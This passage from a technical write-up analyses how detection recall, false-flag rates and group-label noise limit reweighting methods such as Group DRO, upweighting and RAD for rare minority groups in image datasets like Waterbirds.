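| 5% | 96.6% | 18% | 40.2% | 49.3% | 57.3% | 53% |
| 2% | 86.1% | 37% | 29.0% | 40.8% | 45.8% | 70% |
| 1% | 68.2% | 40% | 24.9% | 33.5% | 38.3% | 64% |
| 0.5% | 45.6% | 41% | 20.5% | 26.6% | 33.4% | 47% |

The subset closes more of the gap at intermediate minority shares than at either extreme. At a 5% minority share, the subset consists almost entirely of minority images but contains less than a fifth of the minority, and adding images helps. At 0.5%, recall is more than twice as high, but over half of the subset comes from the majority, and adding images hurts. Recall therefore matters more when precision is already high, while precision matters more as the correlation nears completeness, so both sides of the dispute are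 partly right.

Group DRO's accuracy falls from 57.3% to 33.4% even though it is given every example's group label, so much of the decline is not due to detection errors. Group DRO isn't a strict upper limit, however, since SelecMix, which blends pairs of images and uses no group labels, reached 37.6% at 0.5%.

The limit on upweighting supports the same conclusion. The table assumes that the rebuilt Waterbirds error set keeps its recall of 49% and false-flag rate of 3.1% as the minority shrinks. It shows the largest share of the weight that any λ could give the minority, and how far two improvements would raise that share.

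| Minority share | Rates unchanged | Every minority example found | False-flag rate cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 63% | 89% |
| 0.5% | 7% | 14% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 3% | 14% |

Perfect recall would at most double the limit, so reducing false flags could help much more. At a minority share of 0.1%, false flags outnumber detected minority examples by 63 to 1, and at λ = 100 each one counts 100 times. Kumar is right that upweighting a single majority example does little harm, but the combined harm from all of them soon becomes large.

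Recall still matters because repeating an image doesn't provide a new one, and the limit doesn't account for this. The random swaps on Waterbirds did little harm when the error set held 117 of 240 minority images. Missing two minority images would probably matter more if the training set had only five, although nobody seems to have tested this.

### Group labels with a known error rate

Comparing detectors always changes several things at once. A cleaner test corrupts a known fraction of the true group labels. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RAD, does this by flipping each image's shortcut label (the background, for instance) with probability p while keeping the class labels correct. This is equivalent to using a detector with a recall of 1 − p and a false-flag rate of p.

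They analyse two methods that balance the groups, upweighting and subsampling, and prove that both lead to the same model when data are unlimited. With a true minority share of π, the apparent minority share is

m = (1 − p)π + p(1 − π)

If the classes are equally large, balancing gives half of the weight to the apparent minority, of which a fraction (1 − p)π/m is real. It gives the other half to the apparent majority, which also hides a few minority examples. The true minority's share of the weight is then

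(π/2) × [(1 − p)/m + p/(1 − m)]

This is 50% when p = 0 and falls back to π when p = 50%, where the group labels are pure chance. Putting in some values shows how much faster the benefit disappears when the minority is rare:

| Minority share | No errors | 1% of group labels wrong | 5% wrong | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 42% | 25% | 16% |
| 1% | 50% | 25% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

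When the error rate in group labels equals the minority's share of the data, the minority gets about a quarter of the weight instead of the intended half. If the minority is 0.1% of the data, wrong group labels on 1% of examples remove nine tenths of its intended weight.

Stromberg and colleagues also prove that worst-group accuracy falls smoothly as p rises and reaches the level of standard training at p = 50%. In their model, random errors in the groups can therefore remove the benefit of balancing, but they never push accuracy below that of standard training. The proof assumes unlimited data, classes of equal size, a linear classifier with a squared loss, and groups whose features have the same spread and differ only in their averages. It doesn't cover a second model that memorises a few heavily repeated images.

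In their experiments on public datasets, with only 5% of the group labels wrong, RAD, which infers the minority itself, did better than leading methods that rely on the given labels. They also found that results vary considerably more between runs with subsampling than with upweighting. The variation with subsampling is likely to be worse for rare groups, because subsampling shrinks the whole dataset to a few times the size of the smallest group, which would leave 224 images on Waterbirds.

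Newer studies run similar tests but do not repeat this one. Jo and colleagues (2026) and *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) corrupt the class labels but not the group labels. Delzer and Bender (2026) test errors in the group labels but do not control the error rate. They ran each correction method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis. This technique clusters heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction, so that a person can label whole clusters at once.

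Spectral Relevance Analysis worked poorly with complex features and with the severe imbalance of Delzer and Bender's datasets, which limited the methods that depended on it. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, the only one of the five methods that needs no group labels, improved generalisation most consistently. It adds altered copies of training images to the dataset, so it can create counterexamples that the original data lack.
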